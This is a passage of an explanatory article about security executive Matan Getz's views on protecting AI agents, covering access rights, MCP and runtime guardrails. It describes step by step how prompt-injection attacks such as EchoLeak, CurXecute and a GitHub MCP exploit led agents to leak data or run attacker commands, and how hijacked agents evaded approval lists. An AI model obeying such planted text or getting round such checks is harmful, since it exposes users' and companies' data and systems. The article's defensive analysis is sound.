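# Matan Getz on securing AI agents: access, MCP, prompt injection and runtime guardrails

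## Who Matan Getz is and what his argument is about

Matan Getz is an Israeli security executive who co-founded Aim Security, a maker of tools for protecting AI systems, and sold it to the networking and security company Cato Networks in September 2025. He argues that AI agents (software that uses a language model to choose and carry out actions on someone's behalf) are risky because they act on their own, can be manipulated and handle sensitive data. He thinks existing security products cannot protect them, and companies need new controls that monitor an agent while it works and can stop it.

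He addresses this to chief information security officers, the executives responsible for a company's security. He gave his fullest public account in Geneva in November 2024, at the World Economic Forum panel *Defending the Digital Mind, The Emerging Challenges of AI Agents*. He complained there that most companies treated agents as they had treated ChatGPT, either blocking them and losing the benefit or saying yes and letting anyone do anything. He wanted security leaders to write the rules before agents spread, and perhaps to lead the adoption themselves. He does not oppose the technology. When an audience member asked whether the cat was already out of the bag, he answered, "I don't like to sell fear", and earlier he had welcomed the news that a Google agent had found a previously unknown software flaw.

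### Career

Getz and his co-founder Adir Gruss, Aim's chief technology officer, both served in Unit 8200, an intelligence unit of the Israeli military. Getz was its chief information officer, managing 150 engineers, and was also deputy chief information security officer for the whole military. He told FinSMEs (2024), a site that reports on company funding, that he and Gruss had developed "one of the largest" defensive AI projects for the unit. In a FinSMEs interview a few months earlier, he had called his project the military's largest. These details come from Getz himself, and Dark Reading's *Matan Getz*, an author page on a security news site, repeats them in nearly the same words.

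Getz (2024) writes in *Introducing Aim* that his goal at Unit 8200 was to open the organisation's data to everyone who worked with it. This bears directly on his later argument, because an agent similarly becomes useful by reaching a great deal of data, and the difficulty he now describes is how to allow that safely.

Getz said in 2024 that he and Gruss founded Aim in 2023, while Cato Networks (2025) put the founding in 2022. The difference doesn't affect his argument, but the earlier date fits better with his own later account. In *Aim Security is joining Cato Networks!*, Getz (2025) recalled that the first software engineers arrived in November 2022, the month OpenAI released ChatGPT.

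Cato announced the purchase on 3 September 2025. Cato sells SASE (secure access service edge), a cloud service that carries a company's network traffic and applies security checks to it. It did not disclose the price. In CTech's *Cyber unicorn Cato acquires Aim Security for $350 million*, the Israeli newspaper Calcalist estimated the price at $300–350 million in cash and shares, for a company with around 30 employees that had raised $28 million. Globes' *Cato Networks buys Israeli GenAI co Aim Security* cited an estimate of $375 million from the data firm PitchBook.

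Getz went to Cato with the company. On 17 March 2026, Cato Networks (2026) and the trade site SiliconANGLE (2026) both identified him as Cato's vice president of AI security. He may have changed jobs since.

### How agents, prompt injection and MCP work

An AI office assistant that can read an employee's email and send replies is built around a language model, a program that takes in text and produces text in response. The model alone cannot send anything. The assistant becomes an agent when its developers add software that offers the model tools, such as "search the inbox" or "send a message", and runs whichever tool the model names in its output. The software returns the result of each step to the model as more text, and the model produces the next step.

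Suppose the employee asks the assistant to go through the morning's mail and answer anything urgent. The model requests a search of the inbox, and the software runs it and returns twelve messages, including one from a customer who wants a delivery date. Without further instructions from the employee, the model requests the order record, drafts a reply and has the software send it.

*Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*, a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, describes agents as models with access to tools that act directly for a user. Getz's definition is looser. "AI agents are just applications that act on your behalf," he said in Geneva, and by that definition Siri and Alexa count too. He told the panel that the change was in who makes them. Large companies owned the older assistants, but now an employee with no software training can set up an agent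 by clicking through a few menus or describing the job in plain language. Much of his worry comes from the number of agents this produces.

Prompt injection is an attack in which text given to a model carries instructions that the model follows. It works because the employee's request, the developer's standing instructions and the contents of the twelve emails all reach the model as text, and the model can't reliably tell which of it to treat as instructions. Getz (2025) makes this point in *Aim Security is recognized as a Cool Vendor*, where he says that a model has no built-in way to tell whether the data it acts on deserves trust.

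In a direct injection, the attacker types instructions to the assistant. For example, an employee might tell it to disregard its rules about salary records and print the file. In an indirect injection, the attacker plants instructions in something the assistant will read. For example, a stranger sends the employee an email containing an instruction, in white type on a white background, to find the latest customer contract and forward it to an outside address. When the employee asks for the usual email summary, the assistant fetches the stranger's message, the model treats the hidden line as an instruction, and the software finds the contract and sends it. Researchers call this kind of attack zero-click because the employee doesn't have to open the message.

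All the conditions Getz names are present here. The assistant sends mail without asking, a stranger's text can steer it, and it can open contracts. This particular theft would fail if any one of these conditions were missing.

Attacks of this kind have worked against widely used products. In 2025 Aim's researchers published one, named EchoLeak, against Microsoft 365 Copilot, Microsoft's office assistant. On 3 December 2026 Vitaly Simonovich of Cato published three more against the same assistant, also through email. *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) calls them data exfiltration chains, meaning sequences of steps that carry data out of the company. People outside Getz's company also regard the weakness as basic. In SE Radio's *Max Corbridge on Securing AI Agents* (2026), Corbridge, an ethical hacker who runs his own security company, compared the present with the early web, when attackers could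 slip database commands into web forms almost anywhere. According to the programme's summary, the leading AI laboratories themselves describe prompt injection as effectively unsolvable.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting AI applications to outside tools and data. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, released it on 25 November 2024. Before that, developers tended to write a separate connector for each pair of application and system, so five AI applications and ten company systems could need fifty connectors. With MCP, each application adds support for the standard once and each system needs one MCP server, for a total of fifteen implementations.

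MCP divides the job among a host, a client and a server. The host is the AI application the employee uses, here the email assistant. The server is a program that offers tools or data, here access to the mail system. The client is a component inside the host that keeps up the connection to one server. A tool call then runs like this:

1. On connecting, the client asks the server what tools it has. The server returns each tool's name, a description in ordinary language and the inputs it needs. For "send a message" these would be a recipient, a subject and a body.
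2. The host gives those descriptions to the model together with the employee's request.
3. The model produces a request to use the tool, with the inputs filled in. The host may ask the employee to approve it.
4. The client passes the request to the server as a short structured message. The server sends the email and returns a result.
5. The host adds the result to the text in front of the model, which goes on to the next step.

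Text from outside enters this sequence at two points. A malicious server can put instructions for the model in its tool descriptions, and a legitimate server can return a stranger's email that contains instructions. Servers can also have ordinary software flaws. Aim Security warned on its website that attackers could run commands through MCP servers that do not check their inputs.

A runtime guardrail inspects an agent's inputs, outputs or actions while the agent is working and can block them. For the email assistant, one guardrail might scan each incoming message with a classifier, a model trained to label text as a likely attack or as harmless. Another might check anything the assistant sends for contract terms or account numbers. A third might block an action regardless of the wording, such as forwarding a contract to an unknown address, because the assistant has no good reason to do that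 just after reading a stranger's email. Cato Networks (2026) says its AgentSense product, launched on 17 November 2026, is of this third kind and stops harmful actions before the agent carries them out.

Access rights are set in advance, while guardrails are applied as the agent acts. The argument for adding guardrails to access rights is that agents are unpredictable. Cisco Talos, the threat-research group of another company that sells security products, points out in *Agentic AI security* that an agent may do the same task differently each time, so fixed lists of allowed and forbidden actions may not be enough.

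Getz uses the word "guardrail" more broadly than this, to mean any expectation that a company wants a machine to meet. He told the Geneva panel that people arrive at work knowing roughly how to speak and behave, but somebody has to write all of that down for an agent. His example was an assistant that helps with loan decisions, where the owner must decide which topics it may discuss. He saw it as an advantage that the owner can write such rules in plain language, but admitted that it is hard to make them strict and still leave the agent room to do its job.

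### What he has said, and when

The public record is small. It starts with the announcement of Aim's first funding round on 31 January 2024, when Getz said that existing security products could not sufficiently deal with the new kinds of attack on generative AI. CTech used the remark as the subheading of *Aim Security raises $10 million to secure GenAI enterprise adoption* (2024). A longer version of the statement in Jewish Business News adds a comparison with cloud computing, which also led to a new set of security products. Two funding interviews with FinSMEs date from the first half of 2024. The post *Introducing Aim* is dated 23 October 2024, but Getz mentions only the first funding round in it, so he probably wrote it months earlier.

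In the interviews and the post, Getz talks about chatbots, office copilots and employees who enter confidential data into them, but never about agents. He was already saying that older tools could not cope, and FinSMEs printed his claim that established products for preventing data leaks could not see what people typed into a prompt. So he had reached his conclusion before he made the argument about agents that he now uses to support it. This could be because the older tools really do have a general blind spot for language, or because he is a founder with a product to sell. His 2024 statements are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

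The Geneva panel of 13 November 2024 is the best single source for Getz's views. He spoke at length and without a script, alongside a university researcher and another company's security chief. He described three risks, four requirements for any agent, and a common mistake in how companies give agents their permissions. The published transcript was generated by speech-recognition software and contains errors. For example, in Getz's warning that companies which block AI "introduce fiction", the last word should surely be "friction". The panel took place twelve days before Anthropic released MCP, so none of his remarks there are about MCP, although some may apply to it.

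Getz first wrote about MCP under his own name in the *Cool Vendor* post of 10 September 2025, a week after the sale. He wrote that MCP connections widen the range of things an agent can reach, and that companies should keep an inventory of their agents and MCP servers. He also argued that classifiers alone will always trail behind new attacks. The post is the most technical piece he has signed, and it is an advertisement marking Aim's appearance in a report on promising suppliers by the research firm Gartner. In a disclaimer at the foot of the post, Gartner states that it endorses no vendor.

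The only statement from Getz in 2026 is a quotation in Cato's product announcement of 17 March. Getz said that AI is changing both "the threats we face and the defenses we need", and used the rest of the quotation to recommend two Cato products. Cato has since published a good deal about agents, including AgentSense and Simonovich's research, but that is the company's work, so we can't be certain it reflects Getz's own views.

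He has sold the kind of product he recommends throughout. When an audience member at the Geneva panel asked how to keep agents doing what their makers intended, Getz's answer began "this is exactly what we do". His advice to companies also matches what his employer offers. He tells them to find their agents, record what the agents do and limit them in real time. Cato Networks promises on its sales page for agent security to discover a customer's agents, log every interaction and apply runtime controls. CTech counted him among the biggest beneficiaries of the sale, and part of the price was paid in shares.

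He could still be right. People who sell defences often see attacks early, and his company's researchers did find a vulnerability in a Microsoft product. But he gave no figure at the panel or in the *Cool Vendor* post for how many attacks the older tools miss or how many Aim's product stops.

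## Deciding what an agent may do and reach

A company that neither bans agents nor allows everything needs rules, and most of what Getz said in Geneva is about what those rules should contain. A week after the panel, Getz (2024) called the choice between blocking and allowing an "outdated binary approach" in *Reflections from the WEF Annual Meeting on Cybersecurity 2024*. He told security leaders to draft a clear policy on which uses of agents the company approves, and to find out what sensitive data the agents learn from or can reach. On the panel, he had admitted these policies take time to define and are very hard to enforce. But he said large financial and manufacturing companies were already writing their own because they expected outside regulation to come too late.

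### Three risks and four requirements

The first risk Getz listed was an agent acting without human confirmation, such as by making payments or decisions on someone's behalf. The next was manipulation. An agent may do its intended job well but behave unpredictably when someone pushes it outside that job. Attackers can do this deliberately, but he said employees can also do it by accident, and small shifts in an agent's data can have the same effect. The last risk was access to sensitive data. Agents need data to be useful, so the most useful ones can often leak the most.

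The Frontier Model Forum's 2026 brief uses a similar list, which some practitioners call the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. This list is narrower than Getz's because it only describes how an attacker gets data out. Getz's list also covers an agent that does harm without leaking anything, such as by paying a false invoice. But the trifecta gives companies a rule they can check, and Getz gave the panel no such test. The rule is that no high-risk agent should have all three properties at once. An email agent could meet it by reading only mail from trusted senders or by writing only to approved recipients.

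Getz named four characteristics a company should define for every agent: purpose, accountability, discoverability and trustworthiness. He wasn't sure that an agent with all four would be secure, but thought its owner would be "on the right path".

He used "purpose" to mean a narrow job. He asked whether an online shopping assistant should sell only clothes or also chemicals, and compared good agents to microservices, the small single-task programs that developers combine into large applications. He said somebody must also be accountable for the agent from the day it is created. He explained discoverability by saying that everything needs to be auditable. This combines two requirements, that a security team can find the agent and that it can reconstruct what the agent did. He did not define trustworthiness, but came closest in a later answer about limiting agents in real time.

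An agent's purpose matters most for access, because nobody can decide which files it needs without knowing what it is for. Purpose also matters for actions that the access rules permit. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for security chiefs, describes an invoice agent that notices a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it so that invoice processing can continue. The vendor and the amount may both be within the agent's limits, but renewing means signing a contract, and nobody gave the agent that job. A purpose written only in a policy document would not stop the payment. OpenAI recommends checking each important action against the task as well as the payment limit, and requiring separate approval for any new commitment.

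### Permission inheritance

Getz told the panel that companies make a "very common mistake" when they let the person who creates an agent give it all of their own access rights. He accepted that an agent with a human in the loop might have access to sensitive data, but he doubted that an agent running by itself and at scale should have the same rights. The moderator, Grant Waterfall of the consulting firm PwC, replied that people would generally expect the rights to carry over.

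Getz had raised a related problem earlier in 2024, when Aim announced its first funding. He told SecurityWeek, a security news site, that generative AI tools connected to a company's systems may "flatten the authorization layer", meaning the checks that control who can open what. He didn't elaborate. One likely reading is that a company gives its finance, legal and sales staff different access rights, then installs an assistant that can read all three departments' files and use them to answer anyone's questions. He was talking about workplace AI tools in general, and mentioned agents separately as something companies were using to improve their own applications.

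In an invented example, an employee in accounts can read 50,000 files and send email. She builds an agent to match invoices with purchase orders. The agent needs only 200 files and no outgoing email, but it inherits all her access. A fake invoice then arrives with hidden instructions, and the agent follows them.

| Rights the agent has | Files it can read | Files it can email to the attacker |
|---|---|---|
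| Everything the employee has | 50,000 | up to 50,000 |
| The employee's files, but no email | 50,000 | 0 |
| The 200 files, with email | 200 | up to 200 |
| The 200 files, and no email | 200 | 0 |

With inherited rights, the hijacked agent exposes 250 times as many files as the job needs and can send them out. Taking away email is enough to bring the last column to zero. The limit on files matters if the agent has another way to pass on data, such as writing to a document that suppliers can open, because the attacker could then get 200 files instead of 50,000. OpenAI makes a similar point about an agent that drafts replies to customers. Even if the agent needs approval to send a message, it has still read sensitive records, and the data could leave by other routes.

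Narrow rights don't make the agent harder to hijack. It would still read the hidden instructions and could still match a false invoice to a real order, because matching invoices is its job.

Guidance from 2026 supports Getz's view of inheritance and gives more detail on what should replace it. OpenAI advises companies to give each agent an identity separate from the employee's, with short-lived credentials that work only for a particular task and system. An investigator can then tell the agent's actions from the employee's. The Frontier Model Forum also recommends limiting an agent to the access it strictly needs, an old security principle called least privilege. OpenAI sells agents and belongs to the Forum, so their recommendations are not independent.

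Michael Scott, security chief at the data-access company Immuta, reached the same view. In *Immuta CISO predicts critical AI incidents at major enterprises within 18 months* (Zorz, 2026), he said he first checks whether an agent has its own identity or uses its user's permissions. He wants companies to treat agents as "lower-trust identities". He said one agent may work for several employees with different rights, or create another agent to do part of a task. Those cases are harder than the one Getz described, in which one person builds one agent, and a company can't settle them just by copying somebody's permissions.

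### Keeping track of agents and MCP servers

A company can't set rights for agents it doesn't know about. In his *Cool Vendor* post of September 2025, Getz recommended a list of controls that starts with an inventory of agents, servers and the MCP clients on employees' machines. He wanted companies to record who owns each agent and what actions it takes, and to check its settings for risks. He also recommended that they scan models and test their custom-built agents by attacking them before release. Security companies call much of this posture management, which means listing agents, connections and settings and fixing the unsafe ones before an attacker finds them.

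The list applies some of Getz's Geneva advice, since an inventory makes agents discoverable and naming an owner makes someone accountable. But in the list Getz does not mention permission inheritance or say what rights an agent should have. A settings check could catch an agent with too much access if the company has already decided how much access the agent should have.

An inventory can also miss a danger that comes from using approved tools together. Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes a demonstration on GitHub, a site where developers store and share code. The researchers planted instructions in a bug report on a public project and asked an agent running on Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus to look at the project's open reports. The agent fetched information from the same test user's private projects, including the user's salary, and published it in the public one. GitHub's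 MCP server was working as designed, so a company could reasonably have put it on its approved list. Invariant uses the term "toxic agent flow" for a harmful sequence of tool uses set off by an indirect prompt injection.

In July 2025 Invariant Labs (2025) released a preview of software that looks for such sequences in advance. It maps the orders in which an agent could use its tools. It labels each tool by how far its content can be trusted, how sensitive its data are and whether it can send data out, and then scores the dangerous sequences. Checking by hand soon becomes impossible, because ten tools can form 1,023 combinations and twenty can form more than a million. OpenAI tells companies to test tools in combination and to review a connector again after a meaningful change, since an update may let a read-only connector change data. Getz's list includes neither step, although his call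 for attack testing could cover combinations if the testers thought to try them.

### CurXecute

Getz used the same post to promote CurXecute, a flaw that Aim's researchers had found in Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent. Abu (2025), in *When Public Prompts Turn Into Local Shells*, explains how an attack would work:

1. A developer connects Cursor to Slack, a workplace chat service, through an MCP server.
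2. An attacker posts a message containing instructions in a public Slack channel.
3. Cursor fetches the message through the server, and the model follows the instructions.
4. The agent adds an entry to the settings file in which Cursor lists its MCP servers.
5. Cursor immediately starts the new "server". Starting it means running a command on the developer's computer, and the attacker has chosen the command.

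The command ran before the developer could accept or reject the change to the file. Cursor had the developer's privileges, so the attacker could have used it to steal data or install ransomware.

The flaw, numbered CVE-2025-54135, has a severity score of 8.6 out of 10. Aim reported it on 7 July 2025, and Cursor's developers merged a fix the next day for release in version 1.3. MITRE's *Cursor Agent is vulnerable to prompt injection via MCP Special Files* (2025), the flaw's entry in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, lists all versions before 1.3.9 as affected, so 1.3.9 is the safer minimum. The entry also describes a narrower flaw than Abu does. Cursor asked for approval before editing an existing settings file of this type but not before creating one, so the attack worked only if the project didn't already have the file. The US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded no known exploitation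 as of 5 August 2025.

CurXecute is good evidence for two of the risks Getz named in Geneva, manipulation and action without confirmation. It also shows the danger of inherited rights, because a stranger gained a developer's control over a computer by sending a chat message. It is weaker evidence for his September list. An inventory would have shown a legitimate Slack server, and a scan of the settings would have found the malicious entry only after the command had run. An approval step before Cursor created the file would have stopped the attack, and running the agent in an isolated environment with few rights would have limited the damage.

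Another Cursor flaw from that summer is a better reason to check settings. SecurityWeek's *Several Vulnerabilities Patched in AI Code Editor Cursor* describes how someone with write access to a shared project could turn an MCP configuration that the developer had already approved into a malicious one without triggering a warning. A company that checked its MCP servers only when employees installed them would have missed the change.

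Getz also claimed in the post that Aim's research had "led to the definition of new classes of vulnerabilities", and said that the class of toxic agent flows came from CurXecute. He was wrong to credit his own company with this class, because Invariant Labs published its definition on 26 May 2025, six weeks before Aim reported CurXecute to Cursor. CurXecute does fit Invariant's definition, though Abu's account of the flaw does not use the term.

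### What the MCP rules require

The version of the standard released on 28 July 2026 has fairly detailed rules on access, set out in Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026). To use a protected server, a client obtains an access token, a digital pass that carries permissions called scopes. One scope might allow reading files and another changing them. The client should request only the scopes it needs. If it later tries something its token doesn't cover, the server should refuse and name the missing scope, and the client can ask for a new token. Each server must reject tokens issued for other servers, which limits what a thief can do with a stolen one.

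These rules apply least privilege, but companies must still do much of the work themselves. Authorization is optional in MCP. When a company uses it, the client acts on a user's behalf, and a careless user may approve far more than the task requires. A client that requests an extra scope is also supposed to request its earlier ones again, so an agent's permissions can build up during a long task. The Frontier Model Forum suggests studying an approach in which an agent gets a permission when a task requires it and loses it immediately afterwards.

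The rules also don't apply to MCP servers that run on the user's own machine and exchange text directly with the client. These servers take their credentials from the machine instead. The malicious "server" in CurXecute was a local command of this kind, so a company that followed the authorization rules could still have been compromised by it.

An MCP extension now lets companies control access to remote MCP servers centrally through their usual login system, so employees no longer have to approve each connection separately. Carleton (2026), in *Enterprise-Managed Authorization*, announced on 18 June 2026 that the extension was stable and that Anthropic, Microsoft and the identity company Okta were adopting it. The extension would help with the part of Getz's advice about knowing and controlling connections, but it would not have prevented Invariant's GitHub attack, in which the user was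 entitled to use the server and the agent misused it.

### The cost of narrow rights and human approval

Narrow rights make agents less useful. The Frontier Model Forum gives the example of an agent that updates a calendar every day from the user's inbox. If the agent loses its access after each update, a person or another system has to restore it the next day. Invariant Labs, which sells a more flexible alternative, complains that fixed permissions often restrict what an agent can do.

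It is also hard to know in advance which permissions an agent will need. If the hypothetical invoice agent came across an order stored outside its 200 files, it would have to stop or ask for more access. Travis McPeak, Cursor's head of security, dealt with this problem for conventional software at Netflix. According to the password manager company 1Password, he built a tool that gave programs slightly more access than they needed, tracked what they used and removed the rest. For agents, he would start with no standing permissions, or very few, and let each agent request more from a set suited to its job, while recording what it received and used. This is more practical than expecting an employee to define a perfect set of permissions on the first day, but a person or system still has to judge the requests.

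A person can judge them by approving each one, but this scales badly. Suppose the invoice agent takes 1,200 actions a day and a person needs 15 seconds to check each one. Checking them all would take five hours and probably cancel out the time the agent saves. If only 2 per cent of the actions need approval, such as payments and changes to a supplier's bank details, the person can spend a full minute on each of those 24 actions and finish in 24 minutes. The saving depends on sorting the actions correctly beforehand.

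People also stop paying attention to approval requests. Invariant Labs notes that Claude's desktop application asks users to confirm each tool call by default, but that many choose "Always Allow" and stop watching. The Frontier Model Forum warns that approvals may create only an illusion of oversight if users click through them. Neither organization reports how often people approve something harmful. OpenAI recommends showing reviewers the proposed effect, the data or system it touches, and the destination, because they learn little from the name of a familiar service.

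An approval step is useless if the agent can get around it. Cursor let users list commands that its agent could not run without permission, but SecurityWeek reports that the security company BackSlash found at least four ways for a hijacked agent to evade the list. OpenAI advises putting limits in the system that the action affects, such as a payment system that refuses large transfers. The July 2026 version of MCP makes such checks easier to add, because a server can now answer a request by asking for the user's confirmation without keeping a connection open while it waits (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The database company Supabase plans to use this before an agent runs a query that would delete data.

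Getz objected to bans because they create friction, but strict permissions and frequent approvals also create friction. OpenAI warns that controls which obstruct legitimate work can push employees towards tools their employer does not supervise. It suggests starting an agent with a clearly defined purpose and limited access, then widening the access as the security team gathers evidence that the limits work.

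## Stopping prompt injection while the agent runs

Even an agent with well-chosen permissions has to read text from strangers. Getz therefore wants companies to catch attacks as they happen. His main example is EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot that Aim's researchers found.

### EchoLeak

Copilot can read an employee's email and any files the employee can open. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, describe how a stranger could use that access to steal data with a single email:

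1. The stranger sends an employee an email that looks like normal business but contains instructions for Copilot.
2. Later, the employee asks Copilot a question about work. Copilot searches the employee's mail and files and gives the model whatever seems relevant, including the stranger's email.
3. The model follows the instructions. It picks out sensitive details from the internal material and writes them into the web address of an image in its answer.
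4. The employee's application displays the answer and automatically tries to load the image. The request carries the details to the attacker's server.

This made EchoLeak a zero-click attack. It got past Microsoft's classifier for screening incoming text, its filter for removing outside links from answers, and its limit on which websites the application could load images from. Copilot could not send email by itself, so taking away outgoing email, which protected the hypothetical invoice agent, would not have helped.

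Aim found the flaw in January 2025 and reported it to Microsoft. Microsoft had started on a fix by April and finished it on its own servers in May. On 11 June, Microsoft published an advisory, CVE-2025-32711, and Aim published its research. Microsoft said customers didn't need to do anything and that it had no evidence of anyone using the flaw in a real attack. Customers could hardly have checked for attacks themselves, because a victim would have seen at most what looked like a broken image.

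Reddy and Gujral probably claim too much when they call EchoLeak the first known case of prompt injection stealing data from an AI product in everyday use. *AgentRedBench* (Dingeto and Leeney, 2026) cites a 2024 demonstration in which the security researcher Michael Bargury used a poisoned document to extract passwords and other credentials through Copilot. The claim is safer if limited to zero-click attacks, as in the title of Reddy and Gujral's paper.

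Aim calls this kind of flaw a scope violation, meaning that untrusted text leads a model to use or expose data that the text should not reach. Adir Gruss, Aim's other founder, told Fortune that agents' basic design flaw was handling trusted and untrusted data in the same "thought process".

### Getz's case against relying on classifiers

Three months after the disclosure, Getz used EchoLeak in his *Cool Vendor* post to argue that a defence has to follow what the agent does, detect when untrusted text has misdirected it, and block the action in real time. He said this is necessary because a model can't distinguish trustworthy data from untrustworthy data. He accepted that screening the data with a classifier or writing fixed rules may work for simpler AI applications, but said agents act too unpredictably for either method. He added that a company relying on classifiers alone will always be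 catching up with new attacks.

The first step of his argument is sound, but it doesn't count against classifiers. If the model can't judge what to trust, something outside the model should, and a classifier is already outside it. So the argument depends on his claim about new attacks, which needs evidence. He doesn't reject screening entirely, since the features he lists for Aim's product include removing personal data from text and guardrails against prompt injection.

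His alternative is plausible because the software around a model can know things that the model does not. A mail system can record that a message came from outside the company, however innocent the wording. Getz doesn't explain how Aim's product decides that untrusted text caused an action, but a check based on the origin of each piece of text could treat EchoLeak like this:

| Stage | What the check knows | Decision |
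|---|---|---|
| The email arrives | It came from outside the company | Allow |
| Copilot retrieves it along with internal files | Untrusted text and confidential data are now in front of the model together | Allow, but check what follows |
| The answer contains an outside web address | The employee didn't ask for it, and it includes confidential data | Block the address and show the rest of the answer |

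The check would have to count displaying an answer as an action. Copilot made no payment and sent no message, so a guardrail that covered only payments and messages would have missed the theft.

The check would also need to recognise legitimate uses of outside text. Suppose a supplier emails a link for returning a signed contract, and the employee tells the assistant to upload the contract there. As in EchoLeak, confidential data goes to an address from an outsider's email, but this time the employee wants it sent there. The check can tell the two cases apart only by working out what the employee meant.

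The loan assistant that Getz described at the World Economic Forum panel had a different kind of guardrail, which limited the topics it could discuss. A topic limit would not have stopped EchoLeak, because the employee asked an ordinary work question and got an answer. It also would not stop a loan applicant who hides a line in a bank statement telling the assistant to treat his income as verified, since the assistant would still be discussing loans. Monitoring the agent's actions is better suited to these attacks. But someone still has to define which actions fit the job, and Getz admitted on the panel that strict limits are hard to write.

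Other companies that sell monitoring tools also want to check agents' actions. Ariel Assaraf, chief executive of Coralogix, told Zorz (2026) in *Stop watching what AI agents say and start watching what they do* that he wants guardrails outside the model, between the agent and the actions it attempts. OpenAI tells companies to treat everything an agent reads as untrusted and to enforce limits before harm occurs.

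### How well guardrails work in tests

*AgentRedBench* tests a classifier, the kind of defence Getz distrusts, and the classifier did very well. Dingeto and Leeney work for StackOne, the company that built the classifier. They gave agents 215 tasks across simulated versions of 24 workplace services, including Gmail, Slack and Salesforce. In each run, an honest user makes an ordinary request. An attacking model writes hostile text, and the test software plants it where the agent will read it. Another model judges whether the attack worked. The attacker has up to five attempts and can use the judge's feedback to improve the text.

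These attacks exploit vagueness in the user's request. In one example, a user asks the agent to update a customer's record and email a summary to the account owner. A note planted in the record gives a new address for this customer's summaries, and the agent sends the summary there. Two other types of attack succeeded only 0 to 2 per cent of the time because the user had set an explicit limit, such as "update ONLY the description". This supports Getz's advice to give agents a narrow purpose, at least for individual requests.

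Without a guardrail, the attacks succeeded in 32 per cent of tasks against Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 81 per cent against Google's Gemini 3 Flash, with six other models in between. Even models from the same company could differ widely; the rate for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 was 79.5 per cent. Dingeto and Leeney say the absolute rates are upper limits because they used Haiku to select the tasks, but the ranking of the models is more reliable.

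StackOne's classifier checks what a service returns before the agent receives it. On three of the more vulnerable models, it cut the attack success rate by 75 to 77 percentage points, which would leave a few per cent for Haiku and Gemini 3 Flash. Its false alarm rate was zero on harmless text from realistic runs and 0.2 per cent on artificial examples. A typical check took 39 milliseconds. The classifier also worked on services missing from its training data and on attacks by models from two other developers.

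That is strong evidence that classifiers can handle at least some new attacks, but weaker evidence that they would stop a skilled attacker. The classifier relies on surface features that many of the attacks share, such as official-sounding notices and suspicious web domains, and an attacker who knew this could avoid them. StackOne has also released the classifier openly, so an attacker could practise against it in private.

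Research on attackers who adapt to a particular defence gives more support to Getz. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues attacked 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks (attempts to make a model break its rules). Their attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of the defences, although most had shown attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. Several of the defences were classifiers, but another, MELON, works on a principle close to Getz's. It compares an agent's actions with and without the user's request to find those that outside text caused, and the researchers beat it too. Checking actions therefore doesn't guarantee protection against an attacker who knows how the check works.

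Attackers can also reuse attacks that succeed. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* describes a month-long public contest to attack agents built on 22 leading models. Entrants made 1.8 million attempts, and just over 60,000 worked, or about 3 per cent. The organisers then used the results to build a set of test attacks, which succeeded almost every time on all the agents they tried. The contest tested the agents without add-on guardrails.

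Even a very accurate filter lets attacks through if the attacker can keep trying. Suppose a filter stops 99 per cent of attacks and every attempt is independent. The chance that it stops 100 in a row is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent, so the chance that at least one gets through is 63 per cent. If the model then ignores half of the attacks that reach it, the chance that at least one works falls to 39 per cent. This second layer helps, but the remaining risk is still too high for an agent that can empty a bank account.

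Real attempts aren't independent, so an attacker who learns from each failure should do better than these figures. One who keeps sending the same message might do worse, though repetition can still work. BetaNews' *GenAI vulnerable to prompt injection attacks* describes a contest in which the security company Pangea collected nearly 330,000 attempts. About one in ten got past basic guardrails, and some failed attacks could succeed later with identical wording.

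False alarms limit how strict a company can make the filter. If an agent system takes a million actions a day, a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent blocks about 1,000 legitimate ones. If ten of the million actions were attacks and the filter caught them all, about 99 per cent of the blocked actions would still be legitimate, and staff who review them would soon expect every alarm to be a mistake. StackOne's classifier had a false-alarm rate of 0.2 per cent on artificial text, which would double the number of false alarms, but its rate on realistic text was much lower.

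### Separating instructions from data

Getz's post is about monitoring agents as they are. Researchers have also tried to remove the weakness by changing how agents handle text.

The mildest changes still rely on the model to decide which instructions to follow. Developers can label text from outside and tell the model not to follow commands in it, as Reddy and Gujral suggest. They can also train the model to give the developer's instructions priority over the user's, and the user's over anything a tool returns. StruQ puts instructions and data in separate parts of the model's input and trains the model to ignore commands in the data. These methods make attacks harder, but the model can still be fooled. StruQ was among the 12 defences that Nasr and colleagues broke.

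In *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich introduced CaMeL, a system in which the model that reads untrusted text does not choose the agent's actions. One model receives only the user's request and writes the steps of the task as a short program. Another, which has no tools, reads the emails or documents and extracts details such as a date or an address. Ordinary software then runs the program, tracks where each detail came from, and applies the company's rules before every action.

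An email like the one in EchoLeak could not add a step to this program. It could still affect the wording of a summary, so the company would also need a rule about outside addresses in answers. In the customer record case, the software would have a record that the new address came from text an outsider could edit, and it could require the user's approval before sending anything. CaMeL therefore does much of what Getz asks for, but it relies on the recorded origin of the data rather than a classifier's prediction from the wording.

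CaMeL makes an agent somewhat less useful. It completed 77 per cent of the tasks in a standard set of agent tests, compared with 84 per cent for an agent without the defence. It works least well when the agent can't know the steps until it has read the untrusted text, as when an employee says "do whatever the customer asks in this email". Somebody also has to write the rules. Costa and colleagues at Microsoft built a similar system, described in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025). It labels data by how confidential it is and how far it can be trusted, then uses the labels to decide which actions to allow.

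Most companies can't yet replace guardrails with these designs. A business that buys Copilot can't rebuild it around two models and a rule-checking program, but it may be able to add a product that monitors it. This is the best practical argument for Getz's approach. Microsoft reportedly responded to EchoLeak with options to keep outside messages away from Copilot in some situations, though Copilot can then miss useful information. After the fixes, Simonovich found three more attacks on Copilot.

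### AgentSense and the $10,000 challenge

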